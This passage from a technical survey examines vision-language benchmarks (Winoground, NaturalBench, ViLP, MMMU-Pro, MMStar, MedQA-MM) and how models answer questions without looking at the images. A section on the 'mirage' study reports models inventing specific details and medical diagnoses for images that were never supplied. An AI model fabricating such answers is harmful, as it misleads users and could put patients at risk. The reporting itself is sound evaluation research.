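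People answered about 94% of a sample of the remaining questions correctly, so the balancing did not make them unanswerable. But the three models that now score at chance are the ones Gandhi and colleagues used for the balancing. SugarCrepe also looked unbiased on the models used to balance it, until Udandarao and colleagues tried others. Testing SCoDA without images on a different language model, using both raw and normalised likelihood, would quickly show whether it has the same problem.

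## Two captions and two images at once: Winoground and NaturalBench

Each Winoground item has two captions and two images, with each caption matching a different image, whereas SugarCrepe has no photograph that fits the other caption. In *Winoground*, Thrush, Jiang and colleagues (2022) took the idea from the Winograd Schema Challenge, a language test made of near-identical sentences in which changing one word changes whom a pronoun refers to.

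### The same words in a different order

In one Winoground item, the captions are "there is a mug in some grass" and "there is some grass in a mug". The writing rule requires the two captions to contain the same words, or the same parts of words, in a different order. The writer must also prefer the two correct pairings of caption and image to the two crossed ones. This second condition is weaker than requiring each caption to be false of the other image, and that later caused problems.

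Four experts in vision-language research and computational linguistics wrote the captions and searched the Getty Images collection for matching images. They produced 400 items, with 800 captions and 800 images. In 233 items, the swapped words are verbs, adjectives or other words for relations or properties. In 141 they are words for objects, and 26 items swap both kinds.

The rule blocks the matching of words to objects that worked on VQA v2. Finding a mug and some grass in an image doesn't help a model choose between the captions, because both mention the same objects. The absent-object shortcut usually fails for the same reason.

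### Text, image and group scores

A model scores how well each caption *C* matches each image *I*, written *s(C, I)*. CLIP computes this score directly. With a model that generates text, researchers can ask it whether the caption fits the image and measure how strongly it favours "yes" over "no", as *Inference-Time Structural Reasoning for Compositional Vision-Language Understanding* (2026) does for LLaVA.

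Thrush and colleagues define three scores for an item, each either 0 or 1:

- The text score is 1 if, for both images, the right caption scores higher than the wrong one.
- The image score is 1 if, for both captions, the right image scores higher than the wrong one.
- The group score is 1 if the text score and the image score are both 1.

The table gives invented scores for the mug item.

| | Image A (mug in grass) | Image B (grass in mug) |
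|---|---|---|
| Caption A ("a mug in some grass") | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Caption B ("some grass in a mug") | 0.27 | 0.30 |

Caption A scores higher than caption B for image A (0.31 against 0.27), and caption B scores higher for image B (0.30 against 0.28), so the text score is 1. Across each row, the caption also scores higher with its own image than with the other, so the image score and the group score are also 1.

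Now suppose the model scores image B 0.05 higher with either caption, perhaps because it is a clearer picture. The right-hand column becomes 0.33 and 0.35. Caption B still scores higher than caption A with image B, so the text score stays at 1. But caption A now scores higher with image B (0.33) than with image A (0.31), so the image score and the group score drop to 0.

### Why a text-only scorer gets zero

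A scorer that sees only the captions gives a caption the same score whichever image comes with it, so *s(C, I) = g(C)* for some function *g*. To get a text score of 1, it would need

$$g(C_A)>g(C_B)\ \text{ for image A}\qquad\text{and}\qquad g(C_B)>g(C_A)\ \text{ for image B}$$

The two inequalities can't both hold. If *g* differs between the captions, the scorer picks the same caption for both images and is right for only one of them. If *g* is equal, neither inequality holds. The text score and group score are therefore 0 on every item, no matter how the scorer rates captions.

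The proof also covers scorers that score the caption and image separately and add the results. If *s(C, I) = g(C) + h(I)*, then *h(I)* is the same for both captions and cancels, which leaves the same contradiction. Any model that passes a Winoground item must therefore have combined the caption with the image in some way. Hessel and Lee's test reduces a model to this additive form.

Random scoring does better than a text-only scorer. It has a 1/2 chance on each of the two comparisons in the text score, so it passes with probability 1/4, and the same is true of the image score. For the group score, the two correct combinations must both score higher than the two crossed ones, so they must be the top two of the four scores. Only one of the six equally likely top pairs is correct, so the chance is 1/6.

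*Inference-Time Structural Reasoning for Compositional Vision-Language Understanding* gives this chance as about 0.063, or 1/16. That would be correct if the four comparisons were independent, but each score is used in two of them.

Chance is 1/16 in a different format, where the model makes four separate choices. *Understanding Space Is Rocket Science* (2025) describes such a version for models that generate text, in which the model chooses between two captions for one image, or between two images for one caption. The paper notes that this is slightly easier than the original scoring, because the model can compare the options directly. A text-only model still scores zero if it always picks the same caption. If it picks caption A at random with probability *p*, it gets both images right with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 1/4.

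### Scores below chance

Thrush and colleagues tested 12 kinds of model. They also showed crowd workers one caption and one image at a time, asked whether the two matched, and used the share who said yes as the human score. The table shows some of their results, plus BLIP-2 scores from *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (2026).

| | Text | Image | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
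| People | 89.5 | 88.5 | 85.5 |
| Random scoring | 25.0 | 25.0 | 16.7 |
| UNITER (large) | 38.0 | 14.0 | 10.5 |
| VinVL | 37.8 | 17.8 | 14.5 |
| FLAVA | 32.3 | 20.5 | 14.3 |
| CLIP | 30.8 | 10.5 | 8.0 |
| LXMERT | 19.3 | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| BLIP-2 | 43.3 | 21.3 | 17.5 |

No model in the original study beat chance on the image score or the group score. A score well below chance suggests that the model gives one image a higher score whatever the caption, as in the example with the clearer picture. On items whose two photographs come from the same series, with the same people and background, most models had a group score of zero, while people scored 91.3%. Thrush and colleagues also took this as a sign that the models always picked the same image or the same caption.

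These are mostly models from before 2023, and the results say little about current systems.

### Odd and ambiguous items

Some items are hard for reasons unrelated to word order. In *Why is Winoground Hard?*, Diwan, Berry and colleagues (2022) checked all 400 items and labelled the problems they found. In 38 items, a detail that decides the answer is small, blurred or hidden in the background. In 56, at least one image is unrealistic or very unusual. In 50, the wording is awkward or wrong, as when the caption for a picture of a boat reads "the water rests below the sail". Others need outside knowledge, for example that a lizard is cold-blooded. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites the share that need complex reasoning as 19.5%, or 78 items.

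Other items are too easy. Where the swap changes the meaning of a word, as with "banana split" or "fishing for compliments", the two captions describe different things, so recognising the objects is enough to match captions to images. These were the only items on which CLIP beat chance on all three scores. CLIP also had a higher text score than people, 80.8% against 76.9%, on the 26 items with both kinds of swap, such as "presenting the watch" and "watching the present".

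The most serious objection concerns items in which a caption fits both images, or fits neither exactly. A person who sees both captions and both images can match them, but a person or model that judges one caption-image pair at a time may not be able to, so even a perfect judge could score zero. In one such item that Thrush and colleagues found, all ten workers accepted a caption about a kid with a magnifying glass looking at someone for both pictures, although in one of them the kid only holds the glass. People's group score on such items was 41.2%. Thrush and colleagues expect that people would do much better if they saw both captions and both images together.

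Diwan and colleagues left 171 items out of all these groups, and the three models they tested still did poorly on them. The odd items therefore lower the scores but don't explain why the models do poorly.

They also tested whether the shared vocabulary made the task hard by rewording the captions with synonyms and paraphrases and combining the scores. The group scores of CLIP, UNITER and LXMERT rose by one point at most. In UNITER and LXMERT, the internal representations of the two captions were usually easy to tell apart, so the researchers concluded that the difficulty is in connecting the difference to the image.

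Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj also complain that the format gives no credit for partial understanding. Diwan and colleagues offer a remedy, which is to have models search all 800 images for the one that fits a caption. CLIP placed the right image among its top five for 72.4% of captions and LXMERT for 18.6%, although both have very low group scores. LXMERT often failed to recognise what a caption was about, while CLIP often found the right pair of images and then confused the two. Researchers now also report scores for each of Diwan and colleagues' groups, as *Long Story Short* (2025) does.

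### NaturalBench: finding the pairs with a model

Experts wrote Winoground by hand. *NaturalBench* (2024) applies the two-by-two format to questions and uses models for much of the construction. Each item has two images and two questions. The answer to one question is "yes" for the first image and "no" for the second, and the other question has the opposite answers.

The researchers started from two collections of photographs with human-written captions, Flickr30K and DOCCI. In Flickr30K, they searched for pairs of photographs whose captions both CLIP and BLIP-2 mismatched, meaning that at least one of the four comparisons behind Winoground's group score failed. They found about 2,000 pairs, and annotators removed about 800 in which one caption could describe both photographs.

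ChatGPT then received the two captions, without the photographs, and wrote two questions with opposite answers. Two annotators answered each question for each photograph, with "Unanswerable" as a third option. The researchers kept a question only if both annotators agreed on the right answer. For example, they dropped a question about whether a motorcyclist wears a red and white uniform because the answer was "yes" for both photographs. When a question failed, ChatGPT wrote another, up to three times. The English part of the benchmark has 1,900 items, which make 7,600 combinations of image and question. About a quarter of the combinations use multiple-choice questions with two options.

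A benchmark needs to balance its answers for each question as well as for each image. MME includes both a "yes" and a "no" answer for each image, but the answer to "Does this artwork exist in the form of a painting?" is "yes" 97.5% of the time. To measure the effect of such imbalances, the researchers trained GPT-3.5, without any images, on half of each of six popular benchmarks, including MME and MMMU, and tested it on the other half. It did much better than chance, and on some benchmarks it matched LLaVA-1.5, which had trained with the images.

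With the same procedure, GPT-3.5 did no better than chance on NaturalBench. This follows from the benchmark's design, as it did for NLVR2's text-only baseline. But answering a question such as "Is anyone using an umbrella?" may only require finding an umbrella in the image.

The choice of photographs has a large effect on scores. When the researchers paired Flickr30K photographs at random and had GPT-4 write the questions in the same way, GPT-4o answered all four combinations correctly for 72.5% of items, compared with 38.3% for the pairs that CLIP and BLIP-2 had confused. A version of LLaVA-NeXT scored 86.0% on the random pairs and 15.9% on the confused ones. Text-only models can't solve either set, but the random pairs are probably easier because they differ in obvious objects.

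Selecting items that models get wrong has a drawback, as Feng and colleagues warned. The NaturalBench paper stresses that it did not select questions against any particular question-answering model. But many of the open models it tested use a version of CLIP to process images, so the selection may lower their scores more than other models' scores.

### Models that repeat an answer

The paper reports ordinary accuracy and three stricter kinds. Question accuracy requires the model to answer a question correctly for both images, image accuracy requires it to answer both questions correctly for an image, and group accuracy requires all four answers to be correct. The last column of the table, calculated from the other columns, is the share of questions that the model answers the same way for both images. The two images have opposite correct answers, so a model that is right on exactly one of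 them must have given the same answer twice. The share is therefore twice the difference between ordinary accuracy and question accuracy.

| | Accuracy | Question accuracy | Image accuracy | Group accuracy | Same answer for both images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.5 | 94.6 | 95.0 | 92.1 | about 6 |
| Random guessing | 50.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 6.3 | 50 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | 68.9 | 39.6 | 44.6 | 14.8 | 59 |
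| GPT-4o | 81.6 | 64.4 | 66.4 | 39.6 | 34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2 | 67.5 | 68.8 | 47.3 | 31 |
| OpenAI o3 | 86.1 | 73.4 | 75.0 | 55.1 | 25 |

The newest models in the comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, date from 2025. Today's leading models are several versions ahead and probably score higher.

LLaVA-1.5 gave the same answer for both images more often than random guessing would, and got both wrong for fewer than 2% of questions. If its mistakes were independent, its question accuracy would be 0.689², or about 47%, but it was 39.6%. So its answers depended partly on the question alone. For o3, independent mistakes would give 74.1%, and the actual figure was 73.4%, so there is little sign of such a bias.

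The researchers also measured how much this habit lowers scores. They compared the probabilities that a model assigned to the two possible answers and moved the cut-off between them separately for each item, so that the model had to give each answer to two of the four combinations. GPT-4o's group accuracy rose from 40.5% to 75.6% and LLaVA-1.5's from 14.4% to 49.7%. Part of the increase comes from an easier test, because the model now only has to rank the right two combinations above the other two, as in Winoground's group score, which raises chance accuracy from 1/16 to 1/6. Even so, the models evidently extracted more from the images than their original answers showed.

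This correction can't help in practice, since it requires knowing that the images belong together. A single cut-off for all items raised GPT-4o's group accuracy only from 40.5% to 40.7%. Dividing each answer's probability by its probability without the image, much as Lin and colleagues did for captions, lowered group accuracy to 37.6%.

### ViLP: when the picture contradicts what everyone knows

Goyal and colleagues could not find second photographs for some of VQA's questions, such as those about the colour of bananas. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs*, used image generators to make such pictures. Their benchmark, ViLP, has 300 questions, each with three images and three answers. The text suggests one answer, called the prior answer. The other two, the test answers, are right only because of an unusual image.

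One question combines the statement that a violin usually has four strings with a request for the number on the violin in the picture. In one picture it has three. Another combines the statement that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris with a request for the city, and one picture shows the tower in Beijing. People wrote most of the questions, with suggestions from language models, and reviewers sometimes had to search through hundreds of generated images to find one that fitted. Each answer is a single word, which a program checks against a list of synonyms.

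The next table gives accuracy in percent, with and without the opening statement of fact.

| | Test answers, with fact | Prior answers, with fact | Test answers, no fact | Prior answers, no fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98 | 100 | 99 | 97 |
| GPT-4o, text only | 0 | 92 | 0 | 71 |
| GPT-4o | 66 | 91 | 56 | 88 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70 | 84 | 59 | 87 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | 35 | 81 | 42 | 74 |

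A balanced pair tests whether a model uses the image. Both answers are usually ordinary, so a model that relies on the text still gets one of the two right, and the pair doesn't measure how strongly it relies on the text. ViLP measures what happens when the image and the prior disagree. A model that falls back on the prior gets every test answer wrong, and an image that agrees with the prior serves as a control. When the prompt stated a fact supporting the prior, GPT-4o scored 25 points lower on the test images than on the controls, while people scored about one point lower. Part of GPT-4o's drop may come from the strangeness of the test images, which can be hard to recognise whatever the question suggests.

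Luo and colleagues expected the stated fact to mislead models. It did mislead LLaVA-1.5, but GPT-4o improved by ten points. They suggest that the fact makes clear what the question is about. It may also act as a cue, since a capable model could treat a pointless reminder that violins have four strings as a sign that this one doesn't.

Winoground tests how words combine, so ViLP does not replace it. Luo and colleagues had GPT-4o rate how common the scenes described in both benchmarks are, from 1 to 10. ViLP's prior answers averaged 9.37 and its test answers 1.65, while Winoground's first and second captions averaged 8.05 and 8.08. They conclude that Winoground's two captions are about equally plausible. That doesn't follow from the averages, because the order of the captions within an item is arbitrary. In one of Thrush and colleagues' examples, a tree in a shopping cart is far more likely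 than a shopping cart in a tree. Such differences don't raise Winoground scores, because a model that picks the likelier caption for both images gets no credit.

### Size, generated images and cost

With 400 items, a Winoground score near 50% has a margin of error of about five points either way. VinVL's group score of 14.5% could be from 11% to 18%, so it doesn't differ reliably from chance. Scores for small groups, such as the 26 items with both kinds of swap, are much less certain. Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj recommend using Winoground alongside larger benchmarks such as NLVR2. Thrush and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset is small and expert writing is slow, but say they prioritized clean annotations over size. NaturalBench's 1,900 English items reduce the margin to about two points.

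Generated images can contain cues that give away the answer, as Udandarao and colleagues found for benchmarks where only the wrong image is generated. The two-by-two format protects against this because each image is right for one caption, so preferring one image regardless of the caption doesn't help. ViLP also avoids the problem because all its images are generated, so being generated doesn't distinguish images for its prior answers from images for its test answers.

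However, ViLP's pictures look like cartoons, and a model might treat that style as a sign of something unusual. Luo and colleagues remade 45 of the benchmark's question-and-answer pairs with more realistic images. Accuracy on the test answers fell by 0 to 4.4 points for the four models they tried. The drops fit the suspicion, but with so few images, even the largest is only a handful of answers.

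Using models to write items has not made them cheap. NaturalBench took around 500 hours of annotators' time at $14 an hour, or about $7,000. Excluding the cost of running the models, that is roughly 92 cents for each English combination of image and question, compared with 18 cents for an NLVR2 example. Generating ViLP cost about $2.50 for each combination of question, image and answer, excluding the cost of human review.

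The first stage of NaturalBench also produced a substitute for Winoground that took less work to make. The 1,200 pairs of Flickr30K photographs that passed the annotators' check, with their original captions, form a test in Winoground's format, three times its size. The best model tested, a version of Google's SigLIP, had a group score of 42.1%. But unlike Winoground's captions, the two captions in a pair were not written to use the same words, so a model can often tell them apart by the objects they mention.

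## Exam and medical questions: MMMU, MMStar and the mirage study

NaturalBench and ViLP pair a question with several images that give it different answers, but this rarely works for exam questions. One question in MMMU, a set of college-level problems, comes with a political cartoon in which a standing figure represents the Grange. The question is which group gave the Grange its strongest support, and the answer is "Western farmers" whatever the cartoon looks like. Llama-3-70B, a text-only language model, answered correctly by using the fact that the Grange was an American farmers' organisation.

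*MMMU* (2023) has 11,550 questions, about 94% of them multiple choice. *MMMU-Pro* (Yue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a revised version of the benchmark, reports that they come from college exams, quizzes and textbooks. The people who wrote such questions wanted to test students' knowledge and had little reason to care whether someone could answer without the picture. One MMMU question asks for the five stages of a viral infection, labelled A to E in a figure. Llama-3-70B replied that it did not see the image, but it still answered correctly by picking the option that lists the stages in their usual order, which the figure's letters also follow.

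Researchers who build benchmarks from existing exams can't control how people wrote the questions, so they have mostly tried to find and remove the ones that models answer without the image.

### Knowledge, giveaways and leaked questions

In *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) gave 22 language models the questions from six popular benchmarks without the images. GeminiPro got 42.9% right on MMMU, where guessing gives 22.1%. For 57.2% of the questions in ScienceQA and 46.2% of the diagram questions in AI2D, at least six of the eight strongest models answered correctly.

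Some questions need only general knowledge, such as "What is the capital of Nebraska?" asked about a map. Others contain their own answer, such as one that asks for the shape of a "round dirt circle". Chen and colleagues also suspected that some questions had leaked into the training data of image-capable models. To check, they tested these models without images and compared their scores with those of the language models they were built on. Sphinx-X-MoE scored 43.6% on MMMU, compared with 25.7% for its base model, Mixtral-8x7B. Yi-VL-34B scored 68.6% on ScienceQA, compared with 53.6% for its base model. The researchers took gaps like these as evidence of leakage.

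Refusals and badly formatted answers from the language models may be a simpler explanation for much of the gap. The MMStar paper also reports scores for these models after they were shown two worked examples, which reduces both problems. Yi-34B then scored 67.9% on ScienceQA, less than one point behind Yi-VL, and Mixtral scored 35.1% on MMMU, which halves the gap to Sphinx. Leakage could still account for the rest.

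### Two filters

Chen and colleagues built MMStar by filtering the six benchmarks in three steps. First, eight language models answered every question without the image, and the researchers dropped any question that more than two of them got right. Next, 16 vision-language models answered the remaining questions with the images, and the researchers used the results to sort the questions into four levels of difficulty. Finally, people reviewed questions by hand and chose 1,500 that need the image. *Losing Visual Needles in Image Haystacks* (2024) lists their sources: 424 from SEED-Bench, 366 from MMBench, 345 from MathVista, 196 from AI2D, 100 from MMMU and 69 from ScienceQA.

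The first step also removes some questions by chance. If eight models guess independently among four options, three or more will be right 32% of the time. The filter would therefore discard about a third of the questions whose text gives no help.

The best of the 16 models, a high-resolution version of GPT-4V, scored 57.1% on MMStar, while GPT-4V averaged 66.0% on the six original benchmarks. The drop can't be attributed to shortcuts alone, because the researchers also considered difficulty when choosing the questions.

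Yue and colleagues used a stricter definition of a blind success for MMMU-Pro:

1. Four open language models answered each MMMU question ten times without the image, and had to choose an answer even if they replied that they needed to see it. A model counted as able to answer a question if it was right more than five times. The researchers removed the question if at least three of the four models could answer it, then drew 1,800 questions at random from the rest, 60 for each of 30 subjects.
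2. They raised the number of options from four to as many as ten. GPT-4o wrote the new options, Claude 3.5 filtered them and people reviewed them twice. The reviewers also dropped 70 questions that had no clear connection to their image, which left 1,730.
3. Annotators photographed or took screenshots of every question as it appeared on a display, so that a model receives the text only as part of a picture.

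A model that guesses among four options has only a 2% chance of being right six or more times out of ten, so this filter removes almost no questions because of lucky guesses. But it is lenient, since a question stays in if only two of the four models can answer it, even if those two are right every time.

The table shows accuracy at each stage. The human figures are estimates based on the original MMMU results, since nobody took the new test.

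| | MMMU (validation set) | MMMU-Pro, original options | Up to ten options | Up to ten options, as a screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 22.1 | 24.9 | 12.8 | 12.4 |
| GPT-4o | 69.1 | 64.7 | 54.0 | 49.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68.3 | 63.7 | 55.0 | 48.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 64.5 | 59.3 | 49.2 | 43.3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 56.8 | 52.3 | 38.0 | 24.0 |
| Human experts (middle estimate) | 82.6 | 82.1 | 80.8 | 80.8 |

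Removing the questions that text-only models could answer lowered these four models' scores by only about five points, while adding options lowered them by roughly twice that or more. Yue and colleagues conclude that more options leave less room for guessing. Reduced guessing accounts for about half of GPT-4o's loss from the added options. If GPT-4o knows some answers and guesses at random on the other questions, it must know about 53% of the answers to score 64.7% with the original options, and it would score about 59% with ten. It scored 54.0%, so the new wrong options probably also misled it on questions it had got right by elimination.

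### Blind scores in 2026

Newer models do better without the image. In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) gave five cheap models, including GPT-5-Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, questions from 18 benchmarks without the images, eight times each. The models averaged 51.2% on MMMU and 66.7% on AI2D. In 2024, the best language model that Chen and colleagues tested scored about 43% on MMMU and 60% on AI2D. The newer models may have learned more facts, or more of the public questions may have been in their training data.

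Yuan and colleagues first removed every question that the five models got right more than half the time, or more than 80% of the time for yes/no questions. This removed 9,465 of the 23,250. They then removed questions that almost every model answers correctly with the image, and questions with faulty answers or unclear wording. Only 15.7% of MMMU remained after all three filters, compared with 96.0% of ZeroBench, a very difficult set of visual questions.

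The average score of 27 models fell by 20.3% on the 7,262 remaining questions, so the removed questions had made the models look more capable. But the models stayed in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.98.

Strong models do not always score high without the images. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) took 96 questions from each of ten benchmark subsets that test perception or matching captions to images, including Winoground and SugarCrepe. It reduced each question to the right option and one wrong one, so guessing gives 50%. Twenty models scored between 57% and 94% with the images and between 49% and 60% without them. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best of them, dropped from 93.5% to 55.2%, and GPT-6 Luna from 88.4% to 54.3%. Many of these questions ask about a detail of one particular photograph, so general knowledge helps little.

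### Describing images that nobody supplied

The way researchers ask also matters. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to the MIRAGE test of counting and spatial relations, sent models questions about images without attaching any image or mentioning that it was missing. Its test set, Phantom-0, has 200 such questions in 20 categories, from chest X-rays to number plates. Another model, GPT-5, judged the answers, and those that neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed any doubt counted as mirages.

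All the models tested in the mirage study, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. Adding an instruction to base statements on the "visual evidence in the data", a kind of instruction common in benchmark tests, raised the rate to 90–100% for most of them.

The invented details were often specific. Gemini 3 Pro gave the number of a Texas licence plate and counted ninety-eight people in a crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

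The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose a brain scan, a chest X-ray, a heart trace, a tissue slide and a photograph of a mole, 200 times each. The prompt said there was one attachment, but there was none. The model often answered "normal", but it more often named a disease, including heart attacks and melanoma. If an upload fails, a medical system might report a serious illness instead of asking for the image.

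### Keeping most of the score without the image

Asadi and colleagues then ran GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on six benchmarks with and without the images. Three are medical or biological: VQA-RAD (yes/no questions about radiology images), MedXpertQA-MM (expert medical questions) and MicroVQA (microscopy). The other three are MMMU-Pro and two sets of questions about videos. They divided each model's accuracy without images by its accuracy with them and called the result the mirage score. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy without images. The share ranged from 60% to 99% on individual benchmarks and was highest for the medical ones.

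The mirage score does not correct for guessing. A model that scores 70% on yes/no questions with the images would have a mirage score of 71% if it guessed at random without them. On MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 scored 65.5% with images and about 44% without, which gives a mirage score of 67%. Subtracting 20 points, the accuracy expected from guessing among five options, from both figures lowers the mirage score to 52%.

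The paper also states that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was larger than the gain from adding them. Its counts of questions answered correctly without images, given for three benchmarks, don't support this for Gemini 3 Pro. The model answered 335 of the 1,042 MicroVQA questions correctly without images, or 32%, and 68.8% with them, so the images added almost 37 points. On MedXpertQA-MM, the images also added slightly more than the model scored without them.

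Even so, the three models with published counts answered between 45% and 50% of MMMU-Pro correctly without images, although Yue and colleagues had filtered it to prevent this. Random guessing would score about 13% with up to ten options, or 25% if the models received only four, as the paper's description of MMMU-Pro suggests. Filtering with language models from 2024 evidently did not stop models from 2025 from answering many of the questions without the image.

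### A text model that beat radiologists

In a more extreme test, Asadi and colleagues used ReXVQA, a set of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small text-only language model, on 100,000 of the public training questions with the images removed. Qwen2.5-3B came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so its original training data is unlikely to have included the questions. On a private test set, the trained model scored higher than all the frontier models in the comparison and beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average.

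A model this small surely knows less about medicine than a radiologist, so its advantage must come from patterns in how the questions and options were written. But the result does not show that the frontier models use those patterns, because neither they nor the radiologists had trained on the 100,000 questions.

The result also shows a limit to the paper's advice to use private benchmarks. Keeping answers secret prevents models from memorising them in training, but it does not remove cues. The ReXVQA test set was private, but it evidently shared its patterns with the public questions, which were enough to learn them from.

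### Guessing is not the same as assuming there is an image

Benchmark makers often look for questions that don't need the image by telling a model to guess. Asadi and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 the same questions without images in two conditions, either letting it assume there was an image or telling it the image had been removed and asking for its best guess, with a reason. Accuracy was lower in the guessing condition on all three benchmarks they tried. On MMMU-Pro, the model did better when it assumed an image in 23 of the 30 subjects, worse in five and equally well in two.

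A filter that relies on guessing would therefore keep some questions that the same model can answer without the image under ordinary test conditions. The reason is less certain. The researchers suggest that when a model assumes there is an image, it draws on hidden patterns that it doesn't use when told to guess. But they compared the two conditions on only one model, and the guessing prompt also asked for reasons, which may have made the model more cautious. The prompts for both conditions also named the benchmark. In a separate test on Gemini 3 Pro, naming the benchmark raised accuracy without images, which suggests that the model had learned something about those particular benchmarks.

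In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) propose that models produce mirages in two ways. A model may answer from the text alone, or it may form an internal representation of an image that isn't there and answer from that. They had GPT-5-mini judge which questions a person could answer only with the image. These made up 98% of the VQA-RAD questions that led to mirages, compared with 58% for MMMU-Pro and 50% for MedXpertQA. They think a model is more likely to invent an image when the question is short, such as whether an X-ray shows pneumonia, because the text gives it little to work with. If so, removing cues from the text would not stop these mirages. They present this as a hypothesis, since they found correlations in two fairly small models and didn't test causes.

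### B-Clean: removing whatever any model answers blind

Asadi and colleagues propose a remedy called B-Clean, which works on any existing benchmark:

1. Every model in the comparison answers every question without the image, and without being told that it is missing.
2. The researchers remove each question that at least one model got right.
3. Optionally, they train a text-only model on the benchmark's training questions and the removed questions, and also remove whatever it can answer.
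4. All the models answer the remaining questions with the images.

They applied it to three benchmarks and three models, leaving out the optional step.

| | MMMU-Pro | MedXpertQA-MM | MicroVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions before cleaning | 1,730 | 2,000 | 1,042 |
| Questions after cleaning | 428 | 514 | 240 |
| GPT-5.1, before → after | 76.0 → 67.1 | 65.5 → 41.1 | 61.5 → 15.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, before → after | 68.0 → 68.2 | 65.9 → 39.1 | 63.5 → 22.1 |
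| Gemini 3 Pro, before → after | 81.0 → 72.8 | 77.8 → 52.3 | 68.8 → 23.2 |

B-Clean removed about three quarters of each benchmark. The researchers point out that this doesn't make the removed questions bad, since models may have memorised some of them. Many were also removed by chance. If three models guess among five options, at least one will be right 49% of the time, so B-Clean would remove about half of a benchmark whose text contained no cues at all. With more models, it would remove even more.

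The lower scores after cleaning are also hard to interpret. Suppose a model can't make sense of a microscope image and picks the option that the text makes most likely. B-Clean keeps only questions on which that option is wrong, so the model would get every such question wrong, whereas a random guess would be right a fifth of the time. This may be why GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on MicroVQA, below chance, even with the images.

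The models' ranking changed on two of the three benchmarks, which the paper takes as a sign that blind answers had distorted the original order, but the changes are too small to show that. Both times GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places, and after cleaning they were one or two points apart on about 500 questions or fewer, well within sampling error. Gemini 3 Pro stayed first throughout. Similarly, filtering in MMGist lowered the scores but barely changed the order. The paper also cautions that B-Clean scores only allow comparisons among the models used in the cleaning.

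### Clues in the options of medical questions

*MedQA-MM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines why models can answer medical questions correctly without the image. Its 7,706 questions come from six sources, including the image challenges of two medical journals and the health questions in MMMU. The table shows the average accuracy of 13 setups of openly available models.

| What the models received | Accuracy (%) |
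|---|---|
| Image, question and options | 62.63 |
| Question and options | 53.96 |
| Image and options | 43.84 |
| Options only | 29.71 |
| Nothing (random choice) | 22.13 |

Without the images, the models on average kept almost four fifths of their advantage over random guessing. GPT-5.4, which is not included in this average, scored 73.3% with the full input and about 62% without the image.

With the options alone, they scored 7.6 points above chance. The researchers also trained a small model to answer from the options, the source of each question and details such as option length. It did better, scoring 57.78% on MedThinkVQA, one of the six datasets, where chance is 20%, and 51.66% on the challenges from the journal *JAMA*, where chance is 25%.

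Guides for exam writers have long warned against options that contain clues to the answer. Wang and colleagues tested three such clues. They had GPT-5.4 edit the options while keeping the right answer, then compared how 17 model setups did on the original and edited versions.

| Clue | Edit | Questions | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right option is the longest | Lengthen one or two wrong options | 306 | −6.58 |
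| Only the right option has a phrase about location, direction or source | Reword the options | 101 | −4.77 |
| A wrong option contains a word such as "only" or "never" | Replace the wording | 101 | −3.50 |

An edit could also lower accuracy by making a question harder in some other way, so the researchers checked which options models chose. After they lengthened a wrong option, models chose it 9.47 points more often and chose the unedited wrong options 2.87 points less often. When they instead shortened the right option and gave models only the options, models chose it 6.79 points less often. These results suggest that models probably prefer longer options, although lengthening the options may also have made them more plausible. Medical experts reviewed 150 of the edited questions and found none invalid.

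Length mattered much less to the strongest model. GPT-5.4 lost 1.8 points on the lengthened questions, while Qwen3.5-2B lost 10.7.

These clues explain little of the blind score. The 508 edited questions make up under 7% of the total, so the measured losses lower accuracy across all 7,706 questions by less than half a point. The right option is the single longest in 1,664 questions. If lengthening a wrong option had the same effect on all of these, average accuracy would fall by about 1.4 points. Adding the question text to the options raised accuracy by 24 points.

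Images can contain clues too, such as an arrow pointing at a tumour. When the researchers erased such marks from 200 questions, Qwen3.5-35B lost 3.75 points and GPT-5.4 lost almost nothing. In 65 questions, text in the image revealed or nearly revealed the answer.

### The repaired subset

Wang and colleagues used filtering and repair to make MedQA-MM, a set of 1,000 questions drawn from 4,432. On this set, models scored 5.21% with text only and 12.33% with the options only. They scored 26.59% with the image, question and options, slightly below the 28.47% they reached with the image and options but no question.

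The text may still contain information despite the low text-only score. Most of the questions come from sources with five options, so a model that learned nothing from the text should score about 20%. A score of 5% means that the text steers models towards a particular wrong option. This would happen if the selection favoured questions that models get wrong, much as B-Clean does. Ruling out the text-only model's choice and guessing among the other four options would score about 24%, not far below the score with the full input.

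Selecting difficult questions also tends to collect faulty ones, because a correct response is marked wrong when the official answer is wrong. When medical experts examined 70 wrong answers from MedQA-MM, they traced 29 to a fault in the question or its data, more than to any other cause. Human reviewers also found defects in 27.8% of the 695 questions from Yuan and colleagues' 18 benchmarks that none of 12 models ever got right. Wang and colleagues claim only that MedQA-MM has fewer shortcuts. Testing doctors on the 1,000 questions would show how many are answerable.

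### When a blind answer is expertise

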